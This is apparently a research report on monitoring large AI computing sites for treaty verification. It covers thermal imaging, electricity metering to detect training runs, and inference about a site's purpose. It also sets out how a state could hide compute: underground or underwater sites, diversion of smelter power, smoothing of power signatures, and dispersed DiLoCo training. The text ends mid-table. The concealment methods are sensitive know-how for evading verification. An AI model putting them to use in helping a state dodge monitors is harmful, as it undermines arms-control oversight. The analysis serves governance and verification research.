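The table shows how much the 10 MW site would warm a pixel in the best case. This case assumes that the site's whole 2,000 square metres is 10 °C warmer than the surroundings and, for the coarser sensors, falls inside a single pixel. The last column is calculated.

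| Sensor | Pixel width | How often it sees a site | Warming of the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIIRS | 375 m | Daily | 0.14 °C |
| Landsat | 100 m | Every 16 days per satellite | 2 °C |
| ECOSTRESS | About 70 m | Every few days, at varying hours | 4 °C |
| HotSat-1 | 3.5 m | When a customer ordered an image | 10 °C |
| Drone | Well under 1 m | When someone flies it | 10 °C |

The 10 MW site's 2 °C signal in Landsat is smaller than the sensor's 3 °C error, though the difference between two neighbouring pixels is more reliable than the temperature of either. A 100 MW site with ten times the area would fill two Landsat pixels and stand out more clearly. In a VIIRS pixel, the 10 MW site can't be distinguished from ordinary weather variation.

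Cloud blocks thermal infrared as it blocks visible light. *End-to-End Landsat Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction with AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2026) started with 60 daytime Landsat scenes of the New York area from 2022 and discarded eight because less than a tenth of each was usable. Some of the remaining 52 were mostly cloudy, so a particular building would have been visible in fewer than 52. For Singapore, which is cloudier, *From physical surfaces to human-centric heat stress* averaged the clear pixels from three successive Mays into one picture for the month.

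If each pass has probability *p* of being clear, the chance that none of *n* passes is clear is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over a site every eight days. Where three passes in ten are clear, a monitor would have about a one-in-six chance of getting no clear image in 40 days. That delay is acceptable for finding out in which quarter a campus opened, but a training run of a week or two could easily start and finish between two clear images.

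No thermal infrared camera in orbit can monitor a site in all weather, although SatVu's marketing piece *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors round-the-clock oversight "regardless of weather." One satellite also can't watch a site continuously, and SatVu's HotSat-1 failed in December 2023.

### What close-up images have shown

SatVu's best-known picture of a computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that HotSat-1 probably took the picture in 2023, before the satellite failed, though SatVu published it much later. SatVu didn't name the mine, but Riot Platforms runs one in Rockdale that uses about 700 MW. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct thermal signatures in the image, and SatVu says it shows which parts of the site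 are active and which are dormant.

That is plausible at this pixel size. Transformers lose a fraction of a percent of the power that passes through them, so 700 MW would leave a few megawatts of heat in a small number of machines. But SatVu hasn't published the mine's operating records alongside the picture, so outsiders can't check how many active units the picture missed. The picture is good evidence that a satellite can see a very large site working, but it is little evidence about small sites, because the mine uses seventy times as much power as the 10 MW site in the example.

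SynMax, which sells data on energy projects, flew a thermal drone over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, on March 9, 2026. Nebius Group plans six 50 MW units on the site, and industry reports listed the first as operating since October 2025 and the second since February 2026. According to SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), the rows of cooling units across the first building's roof were uniformly cold, and the second building was still a steel frame with some of its wall panels on.

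An observer counting the cooling units in an ordinary photograph would have estimated the first building's capacity roughly correctly, but might have assumed that it was in use. The drone's pictures make it very unlikely that anything close to 50 MW was running that day, though they don't prove that every computer was off. A few racks under test would have given off perhaps a hundredth of the full heat, and SynMax did not publish a flight over a similar building at low load for comparison. The second building was even more clearly idle, since an ordinary photograph would have shown that it was unfinished.

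Satellite images can show that cooling fans are turning, even without a thermal camera. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes coloured smears on many of the cooling fans in a satellite image of Meta's data center in Utah. Satellites usually record the colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade, unlike a still object, is in a slightly different place in each colour and leaves coloured fringes. Epoch AI takes the smears, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that Buildings 1 and 2 are operating. It puts the IT power at 133 MW.

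Checking whether the fans are turning costs little, because analysts already buy images to count them, but the images must be very sharp and taken in daylight. Moving fans suggest that a building is running, though fans also turn during tests. Still fans are weaker evidence that it is idle, because an operator may need only some of them on a cold day. Parked cars add a little evidence that the building is running, since construction crews usually park elsewhere.

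Gas turbines are much easier to see than chillers. A surface at 500 °C, roughly the temperature of a simple gas turbine's exhaust, radiates 44 times as much as one at 27 °C. In PBS's *We Saw What AI Data Centers Don't Want You to See*, the journalist Evan Simon described flying a thermal drone near the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's Colossus data centers. He took off from a resident's garden across the street and, as soon as the drone cleared the trees, saw at least a dozen turbines with strong heat signatures. Some residents hadn't known that there was a power plant.

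These drone flights depended on access that a rival state would rarely have. Simon had a neighbour's permission, and American law lets a company like SynMax fly near a building site. In a closed country, a monitor would have to rely on satellites or on people inside it.

### The dispute over heat islands

In spring 2026, researchers claimed that data centers heat the land for kilometres around them. If this had been right, monitors could have used free, low-resolution satellite data to watch sites start up all over the world.

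The claim came from Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*. They used surface temperatures from MODIS, a NASA instrument, for 2004 to 2024, reprocessed to a grid of 500-metre cells. From a list of more than 11,000 data centers they picked the 8,472 outside dense cities, to avoid confusion with other sources of heat. After removing seasonal changes and outliers, they compared the average temperature in the month each site opened, T₀, with its average over the previous *k* months:

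Δ = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ) / k

With *k* at 60 months, the average increase was 2.07 °C, and individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The team reported warming of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and some effect up to 10 km away. Rogelberg (2026) noted in her Fortune article, *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures*, that the paper had not been peer reviewed. The PBS film later repeated the two-degree figure as something researchers had shown.

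Most of the "AI hyperscalers" in the paper use too little power to warm a circle with a radius of 4.5 km by 1 °C. Such a circle has an area of 64 square kilometres. Ground that is 1 °C warmer radiates about 6 extra watts per square metre, so keeping the whole circle that warm would take around 380 MW, without counting any heat that the wind carries off. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, points out that the paper's sites are mostly smaller facilities of 10 to 20 MW from before the AI boom, so the power required is roughly 20 to 40 times what they use. Judge writes for the Uptime Institute, which serves the data center industry and has an interest in the answer, but anyone can repeat this calculation.

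Judge attributes the warming to concrete roofs and car parks, which absorb more sunlight than the land they replace. This could account for the amount of warming, but it fits the timing badly. Builders clear the land and put up the walls well before a site opens. If the new surfaces caused the warming, much of it should already be present in the year before opening, and the increase over that year should be much smaller than the increase over the previous decade. Marinoni and colleagues found nearly equal increases of 2.03 °C over the previous year and 2.12 °C over the previous decade. A sudden jump in the month of opening also doesn't fit waste heat well, since operators fill their buildings gradually. The jump may be an artifact of the data or the processing. The obvious check would have been to compare the sites with similar places that had no data center, but the team did not do this.

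A study by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation, published in *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026, used 13 years of thermal satellite images to compare twelve data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, with control sites. Harper (2026) summarises it for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. After a data center opened, the ground there was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when the servers' heat should be easiest to see, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and the warming across whole clusters of data centers stayed below 0.3 °C.

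Tests in drier and more continental climates did find warming at night, but it began during construction, before any servers were running. Jing also calculated that regional warming on the scale of the March claim would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release, which agrees reasonably well with the rough estimate above.

The Tokyo evidence is also limited. According to Head Topics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, an article openly hostile to the heat-island claim, the strongest analysis rests on a single building, the one with clearly separate construction and operating periods. The article puts the warming across the cluster at about 0.20 °C, mostly early in the night, when paved surfaces are still releasing the day's heat. Still, the result agrees with the physics and with the small, short-range air warming that Sailor's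 team measured in Phoenix, whereas the March result agrees with neither.

This mostly makes a monitor's job harder. If satellite images show almost nothing at night over large working data centers, the table's best-case figures for coarse sensors may be too optimistic, perhaps because the warm equipment covers only a small part of each site. During the day, a monitor searching for hot spots could miss a working data center because it is cooler than the field beside it. Where coarse images do show a change, the new building itself may be the cause, in which case a warehouse would produce the same change.

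A satellite image of one warm building doesn't establish whether its computers are running. A poster by Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway for HAQAST, a NASA team that puts satellite data to practical use, shows the QTS Atlanta 1 data center as warmer than its surroundings in Landsat images from the first half of 2022. Working out how much of that warmth comes from the computers would require an earlier image or a similar building without servers for comparison. Friedland and Holloway plan to follow several data centers over time, which would help.

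Coarse sensors can detect sources that are hot enough. The same poster describes VIIRS Nightfire, a system that tracks more than 20,000 sites every night and estimates the temperature and size of each heat source. Many of these sites are flares where oil and gas companies burn off gas. A flare can be well over 1,000 °C, so it stands out even when it fills a tiny part of a pixel. Data centers release their heat at 20 to 70 °C, which is too cool to stand out in this way however the data is processed.

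### What electricity use reveals

Electricity is more direct evidence than heat, because a meter records all the power a site draws and the weather doesn't hide it. A facility with a capacity of 130 MW that runs at 70 percent on average uses about 800 gigawatt-hours a year. If its meter shows 80 gigawatt-hours, most of the site has been idle most of the time. The yearly total would be about the same whether a tenth of the computers ran all year or all of them ran for five weeks, but the hourly readings would differ.

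Hourly readings also show how demand varies over the day. Homes, shops and offices use much less power at three in the morning than in the afternoon, while a data center that computes around the clock uses nearly as much at both times. A large, flat load in a place without a smelter or another round-the-clock factory is therefore suspicious. But some computing loads vary, because chatbot use follows people's waking hours and cryptocurrency mines often shut down when electricity is expensive. Swings in power use over seconds or minutes are a clue to the type of workload.

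The utility and the government that regulates it have a site's electricity readings, but a rival usually sees regional totals at most. A site is easier to detect in the total for a smaller region. A new load of 130 MW would raise San Diego's average demand by about a sixth, which anyone with the hourly figures would notice. The same load is little more than 1 percent of New York City's peak demand, less than a warm afternoon can add. A monitor could improve its chances of detecting a site by comparing nights in spring or autumn, when people use little heating or air conditioning. That might reveal a gigawatt site in a big regional grid, but would be unlikely to reveal a 10 MW site anywhere.

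Even without any readings, a monitor can see a new high-voltage line or substation in satellite images months before the computers start. This equipment shows how much power the site could take, but not how much is flowing. Warm transformers, like those in the Rockdale picture, are some evidence of the flow, although a transformer gives off a little heat as soon as it is connected, even when nothing it supplies is running. Someone standing near the line could also measure its magnetic field, which rises with the current.

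Grid records don't show power that a site's owner generates on the spot. According to PBS, companies are building around 80 gigawatts of gas power plants in Texas, and roughly half of that capacity will supply data centers without any connection to the state's grid. One approved off-grid site in West Texas would generate nearly eight gigawatts for a single data center.

Leaving the grid makes a site more conspicuous in other ways. A simple gas turbine turns perhaps 35 to 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so to supply 100 MW it has to burn gas at a rate of 250 to 286 MW. The other 150 to 186 MW leaves mainly through the exhaust, which is much hotter than anything a chiller gives off. Including the heat from the computers, the site releases at least two and a half times as much heat as one that buys its 100 MW from the grid. It also burns around 600,000 cubic metres of gas a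 day, which a supplier has to deliver and bill for, and its exhaust may show up in pollution data, as it did at Colossus 2.

Hot turbines show that a power plant is running, but they don't directly show how much computing goes on next to it. When the PBS team flew its thermal drone over Stargate Abilene, only one of the campus's ten gas turbines was hot. Another 41 turbines were planned, and much of the site was still under construction. Because the campus also takes power from the grid, the nine cold turbines did not mean that nine-tenths of the computers were off.

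## Judging what the computation is for

A bitcoin mine, a cloud data center and an AI training run that each draw 100 MW give off the same heat, apart from small differences in cooling. Even a perfect measurement of the heat from the Rockdale mine would not show whether the building held mining machines or AI chips.

The equipment outside a building sometimes helps show what the computation is for. Bitcoin mines, for example, usually have no rows of backup generators, because an outage costs the owner only some income. But outdoor equipment doesn't distinguish one use of AI chips from another. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150 MW site where Meta runs about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Meta can use them for training or for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Its engineers planned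 the power supply around training, the more demanding use, so Meta could switch between the two without changing the transformers, the cooling units or anything else a satellite can see.

### The rhythm of a training run

Variation in power use over time gives finer evidence. A large training run proceeds in steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data, then all the chips exchange results and update the model. None can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. A chip draws close to its maximum rated power while it computes and may fall almost to its idle level while it communicates. Because thousands of chips do this at the same time, the whole site's power use rises and falls with theirs.

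Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from racks of H100 servers during a large training job in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). Most of the variation in power was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. They write that the swings can reach tens of megawatts in a single data center, and hundreds for the largest jobs. Training also pauses at longer intervals. In the readings in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), power is steady while the model trains and drops sharply whenever the system saves a copy of it. Both teams took their readings inside the facility.

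Servers running inference do not raise and lower their power use in unison, because requests arrive at irregular times and separate groups of servers handle them. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests that inference may therefore cause smaller power swings, but it also notes a shortage of real-world data on how data center loads fluctuate. Bitcoin machines work independently, so their power use should not rise and fall together either.

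The daily rise and fall of chatbot use is only weak evidence of what the computation is for. Use varies less over the day when a service has customers on several continents, and an owner can fill the quiet hours with other work, including training.

The fast rhythm doesn't survive in the heat. Suppose that a 100 MW site's power drops by 30 percent for 0.3 seconds in every second, and that its cooling circuit holds 100 tonnes of water, which is a low guess for a site of this size:

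30 MW × 0.3 s = 9 MJ

9 MJ / (100,000 kg × 4,186 J/kg°C) ≈ 0.02 °C

The water would cool by about a fiftieth of a degree and warm up again within the second, and the metal of the cooling units would smooth out even that change, so a thermal camera would record a steady glow. A monitor would have to measure electricity to see the rhythm.

### How close the meter has to be

The best results come from sensors attached to a single chip's power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. Training was most recognisable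 when the chip updated the model. The chip's power dips briefly during this step because moving data in and out of memory limits the step's speed.

An inspector can also check whether a chip is doing what its owner has declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to an H200 while it was idle or doing inference, and built a program that raises an alarm when the current stops resembling those recordings. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the inspector needs a complete set of recordings from the owner's hardware. When Kimpson left out the recordings of the idle chip, the alarm stayed on for nearly all the time the chip was idle.

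Both experiments used one chip and needed a probe inside the server. A treaty might instead allow a meter on the cable that feeds the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this arrangement in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), but only on simulated data. They assumed that one large job ran alongside small training runs, and that the large job's power dropped by about 30 percent during each exchange.

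A training run's rhythm drifts because one overheated chip or congested cable slows every step, so a program that looks for a fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore cut each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames, measured the strength of each frequency in every frame, and searched for the strongest signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one frame to the next. The method found at least 96 percent of training runs whose owners weren't trying to hide them, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of recordings without a large run.

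A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an error rate of 1 percent would produce about three false alarms a day at every innocent site. To address this, the team accumulated evidence over the day before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test gave three false alarms.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Ordinary records are much too coarse. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which would average out hundreds of steps. Even the power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, which cut the detection rate to about a third in the simulation. A rival that stole a utility's billing data, or even some of the operator's own logs, might not be able to detect the rhythm.

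None of these teams measured a training run from outside the owner's premises. Doing so may be possible on a shared grid, since a large enough swing in power use disturbs the grid. Choukse and colleagues describe an incident in January 2019 in which an unstable power plant in Florida caused oscillations with a driving force of about 200 MW, which stopped only when the plant went offline. Sensors elsewhere on a grid might pick up a training run with power swings of similar size. They would not identify the building responsible, and they would miss a site that generated its own power.

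*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged it "likely difficult" to classify chips' activities from power use if a state was trying to deceive the monitor. The newer experiments are encouraging but don't overturn that judgment, because the real measurements come from single chips and the facility-wide result comes from a model. A positive result from the facility meter also shows only a regular cycle, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that large-batch inference, some scientific programs and power controllers can have one too.

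### Why the rhythm is becoming harder to find

Data center owners have good reasons other than secrecy to remove the swings in power demand. Power lines and turbines have natural frequencies at which they vibrate, and a load that pulses at one of these frequencies can damage them. Utilities may therefore limit how far and how fast a site's demand can change.

One remedy is to give the chips filler work while they wait. Meta did this on a large training cluster, and Ardestani and colleagues report that the pulses disappeared while the training job slowed by less than 3 percent. Nvidia's GB200 has a built-in setting that keeps its power from falling below a chosen floor. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a floor at 90 percent of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. That floor would still leave a detectable swing in many cases, because the chips can briefly exceed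 their rated power, so the remaining range is at least 20 percent of that rating.

Energy storage wastes less power. It charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute, so the grid supplies nearly constant power. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (*EasyRider*, 2026) built a 10 kW prototype that does this for a rack of servers without changing the training software. Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues (*Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System*, 2026) propose combining a battery for slow changes with a supercapacitor, which stores less energy but reacts faster.

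An inspector with access to the building could get around energy storage by placing the meter between the storage and the chips. That wouldn't help against filler work, because the chips themselves then draw steady power. Storage equipment might also be a clue that the owner expects to train models, since few other uses produce such swings in power. Meta's method, though, is only software, so a camera couldn't detect it.

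Changes in training also make it harder to distinguish from answering users. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users. If some machines generate attempts while others update the model, much of the site may look like a chatbot service even though all of it is being used to train a new model.

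A training run can also be split across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. At 1 kW per chip, each group would draw about 5 MW, less than the roughly 10 MW at which satellites become useful. Even if a monitor found one, its size would suggest a modest business rather than part of a frontier project. Links between distant sites are also slower than those inside a building, which gives developers a reason to exchange data less often, and this would space out the pauses that a meter might detect.

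Communication between the chips would be more informative about the computation's purpose than power use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests identifying frontier training by the number of chips, their steady high use, and the pattern of data they exchange. But these measurements would come from the chips or network switches, so the owner would have to let the inspector in or build the reporting into the hardware.

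### What power use leaves open

Monitors may confirm that a training run is happening without knowing who it is for. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, even when its analysis of the site is otherwise complete. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. A foreign monitor would usually know even less about a rival's sites.

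The model itself is equally hard to identify. A run that trains a chatbot and one that trains a protein-design system can use the same chips in much the same way. The size of a run also doesn't determine how capable the model will be. If a developer finds a method that needs a third as many operations, a 50 MW site can do in a month what used to require a 150 MW site, and the improvement doesn't show in its heat output.

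Even the number of operations is uncertain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that very different amounts of computation can produce the same power readings. Energy data therefore puts only a loose limit on the number of operations unless inspectors have further information, such as the results of rerunning the declared work themselves. This is a serious problem for Wasil and colleagues' proposal to infer a site's operations from the energy that reaches it.

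A run may have no definite civil or military purpose while it is under way. The same general model can write software for a bank or an air force, and its owner may sell it to both.

### From evidence to intention

Suppose a satellite finds a 150 MW computing site in a rival state. The monitor considers two explanations. It could be a secret project to train an advanced model for the armed forces, or a site where a commercial cloud company rents computers to ordinary customers. From experience, the monitor expects one such site in twenty to be military, so the odds of a military project start at 1 to 19.

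Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if military) / (chance of the evidence if commercial)

All the chances in the table are invented. The last column gives the probability of a military project after the monitor considers that row and the ones above it.

| Evidence | Chance if military | Chance if commercial | Ratio | Probability of a military project |
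|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 5% |
| Steady heat from 150 MW | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6% |
| A defence contractor owns the site | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 23% |
| Soldiers guard it | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 47% |
| Customs records show one huge order of AI chips | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 64% |
| Engineers from a state AI laboratory move there | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 88% |

The heat barely changes the estimate, because both explanations predict it almost equally well. A sharper image wouldn't help, since the monitor already knows the site is hot. Nearly all the increase comes from evidence about the owner, the guards, the chips and the staff.

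A reading from a good power meter would add little evidence of a military project, because many innocent companies also train models. Suppose the meter detects 96 percent of training runs, with 1 percent false alarms, and half of commercial sites this large train models. The chance of an alarm is then 0.96 for the military project and about 0.49 for the cloud company, a ratio of only 2. An alarm would raise the probability of a military project from 6 percent, based on heat alone, to about 10 percent.

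The 88 percent in the last row is probably too high, because the calculation treats each piece of evidence as independent. If this contractor posts soldiers at all its sites, their presence adds no information once the monitor knows who the owner is, and the figure falls to 70 percent. If the contractor also routinely hires from the state laboratory, the figure falls to 37 percent.

The monitor may also have left out the right explanation, such as a military data center that handles logistics and weather forecasts. Suppose one site in twenty is a center of this kind, 18 in twenty are commercial, and a logistics center is as likely as the secret project to have a contractor and soldiers. If heat, owner and guards are the only evidence, the probability of a secret training project is then about 34 percent instead of 47. The chip order and the engineers are much better evidence against this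 alternative, because a logistics center has little use for either.

Monitors can gather some of this context from a distance. Satellites can photograph guard posts, company registers may identify owners, and customs records may identify shipments. Information about the model usually has to come from people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes will be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including claims about AI models and how developers build them. Interviews require the consent of the country being monitored, but a whistleblower can come forward without it.

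## How hiding a site changes what monitors can see

A hidden site is a computing facility whose owner conceals its existence or purpose. The owner can't avoid producing heat, but can release it somewhere less conspicuous, mix it with heat from other machines, or spread it over many places. The detection floor of roughly 10 MW applies to sites whose owners don't try to hide them, so it must be higher for hidden sites. How much higher depends on how the site is hidden and what new traces the hiding leaves.

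### Underground sites

Burying a site hides the building, its layout and most of its machinery, but rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb the output of a large site, so the heat still needs an outlet. Air cooling for a 100 MW site takes roughly 11,000 cubic metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the speed of a strong wind, that flow needs openings totalling 1,100 square metres, equal to a square 33 metres across. Hotter exhaust would need smaller openings but would stand out more in a thermal image. Many large underground mines use only a few hundred cubic metres per second, so a mine would be poor cover for the ventilation of a 100 MW site but much better cover for that of a 10 MW site.

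Digging out an underground site also leaves traces. If 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in 2,000 square metres, 100,000 of them need 20,000 square metres. With five-metre ceilings, the computer rooms alone take up 100,000 cubic metres. Rock takes up about 50% more space once it is broken, so trucks that carry 10 cubic metres would have to make some 15,000 trips to remove it. A satellite can easily see a spoil heap of that size, but a road tunnel or a mine may produce one just as big. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other projects.

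Once the site is running, ground sensors could pick up vibration from its compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country, because the sensors must be near the site. They add that the owner could damp the vibration. For the owner, the main drawbacks of hiding the site this way are the excavation, the delay it causes and the difficulty of expanding later.

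### Sites inside other industry

Heavy industry provides an innocent explanation for a substation, a steady electrical load and a lot of heat. If a smelter draws 300 MW and its owner diverts 100 MW to computers, the utility's records look the same as before. But at 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, the smelter now makes about 63,000 tonnes less aluminium each year, a third of its output. Fewer ships bring ore and fewer trucks take away metal. A third of the smelting halls would look cold in a thermal image. At an assumed price of $2,500 a tonne, the owner also loses about $157 million in annual sales, less what the smelter saves on raw materials.

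The owner could maintain metal production and bring in another 100 MW, but this would require new transformers and probably a new power line. If the computers used only 10 MW, they would divert about 3 percent of the smelter's power, and ordinary changes in production could easily hide that.

An AI data center most closely resembles other computing sites, such as cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite government figures that put the combined capacity of known mines in the United States at about 10,275 MW. An owner who replaced mining machines with AI chips would have to change some of the cooling inside, but the site's heat and power use could stay much the same. Satellites can't help much, because the building is already known. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore separates the task of accounting for the use of known data centers from that of ruling out hidden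 ones. Inspectors or meters inside a known building can account for its use, but only if the owner admits them.

### Water and private power

A site on the coast can replace its rows of fans with a seawater intake and an outfall, because water carries much more heat than the same volume of air. About 3 cubic metres of seawater a second, warming by 10 °C, would take as much heat as the 11,000 cubic metres of air in the earlier example. The outfall creates a patch of warm water that thermal cameras can detect in clear weather, but coastal power stations and refineries create such patches too.

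Placing the computers under the sea would hide the building as well. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically possible underwater, but only under demanding conditions. Thermal detection would probably work only where the water is very shallow or calm. Underwater microphones might help if an agreement gave inspectors the right to use them.

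Maintenance is the biggest obstacle for the owner of an underwater site, because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair. A monitor would have the best chance of detecting the site during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables normally broadcast their positions. According to the paper, underground sites are much easier to maintain and easier to build in secret, but perhaps easier to detect once they are running.

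A site that generates its own electricity doesn't appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten call on-site generation relatively straightforward at any scale, and note that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power could make it look normal. Gas turbines add hot exhaust and fuel deliveries, which may be easier to detect than the missing power line. Solar panels have no exhaust, but supplying a steady 100 MW would take around ten square kilometres of them, plus storage for the night.

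Nuclear power needs little fuel or land. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly, because reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. But a reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity would make the cooling problem worse, adding 200 MW of waste heat to the 100 MW from the computers. It would also require nuclear fuel and specialists, which intelligence agencies already watch for, although Syria hid a reactor for several years while building it.

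### Training one model at many sites

All these methods leave a large amount of heat in one place. Dispersal avoids this by dividing the computers among sites that each look unremarkable. It used to be of little use for training large models because chips had to exchange results after every step, and links between distant sites were too slow for that. Newer training methods exchange data far less often.

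The best known is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google introduced in 2023. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Each of *k* sites receives the same copy of the model, a long list of numbers written θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for *H* steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved: Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
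4. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again.

In its simplest form, the update is

θ_new = θ + η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

where η sets the size of the update. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous updates, which smooths the path.

Sites that train a model together need less bandwidth if they exchange data less often. Suppose the model consists of 100 billion numbers of two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes, and a training step takes five seconds. If the sites exchanged the whole model after each step, every site would have to send 320 gigabits per second. With an exchange every 100 steps, the average falls to 3.2 gigabits per second, which a good commercial line can carry.

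A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends parts of the model in turn instead of all at once, lets the chips keep training during the exchange, and shrinks each number to four bits, according to *Import AI 398*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark. In the example, four-bit numbers would cut the average to 0.8 gigabits per second. Clark reports that the method reaches similar quality to ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

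The published experiments are still far smaller than frontier runs. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) describes the first tests of DiLoCo and of a related system called Photon. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a newer version of DiLoCo that tolerates failures better. According to the summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this version used 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous distributed training and matched the benchmark scores of training in a single data center. Covenant-72B, a much larger model published in March 2026, was trained over the internet with a DiLoCo-style method.

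| Method or project | Largest model trained (parameters) | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 400 million | Up to eight Nvidia A100 chips |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion | Experiments at DeepMind, with simulations up to 100 billion |
| Photon | 7 billion | Up to five sites on different continents, with one or two H100s each |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Distributed run by the company Prime Intellect |
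| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Training over the internet |

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments the model trains on. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on an assumed trillion tokens would take

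6 × 72 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 operations

A recent frontier training run takes about 10^26 operations, roughly 230 times as many as the experiments used. The experiments show that distant sites can train one model together, but they don't show that this works at the scale that would worry a monitor of frontier projects.

### What dispersal costs in speed

Slow links can waste a lot of computing time. In the example, sending the uncompressed 200 gigabytes over a line of 1 gigabit per second takes 1,600 seconds. If the sites train for 500 seconds and then wait for the exchange to finish, their chips are idle about three-quarters of the time. With four-bit numbers, the exchange takes 400 seconds and can run while the chips continue training, so almost no time is lost. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues more generally that communication stops being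 the bottleneck once the sites take enough steps between exchanges.

If the copies take more steps before they are averaged, they drift further apart because they train on different data. The averaged model may then be less useful than one trained for the same number of steps with the copies kept in sync. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* reports that models trained with DiLoCo on up to eight copies predict text as well as ordinarily trained models. It also notes that few researchers have tested how such models perform on practical tasks after further tuning.

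Fifty copies would be well outside that range. If they needed, for illustration, 30 percent more operations, the owner would have to train for 30 percent longer or add fifteen more sites.

Some evidence suggests that the penalty shrinks as models grow. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work by Charles and colleagues in which these methods became more effective with model size and, in certain settings, outperformed ordinary training. It also says they tolerate sites dropping out and returning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious, repeating an earlier judgment that nobody knows how far such training can keep up with the frontier. But it warns that if such training does keep up, frontier runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. The growth of the models in the table, from 400 million parameters in 2023 to 72 billion in 2026,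 supports that warning, though the ten-year estimate is a guess.

### One site or fifty

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100-equivalents and can install them at one site of 100 MW or at fifty sites of 2 MW. The staffing row in the table is based on an assumed ten technicians on duty at all times at the large site and one at each small site. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people.

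| | One site of 100 MW | Fifty sites of 2 MW |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 2,000 at each |
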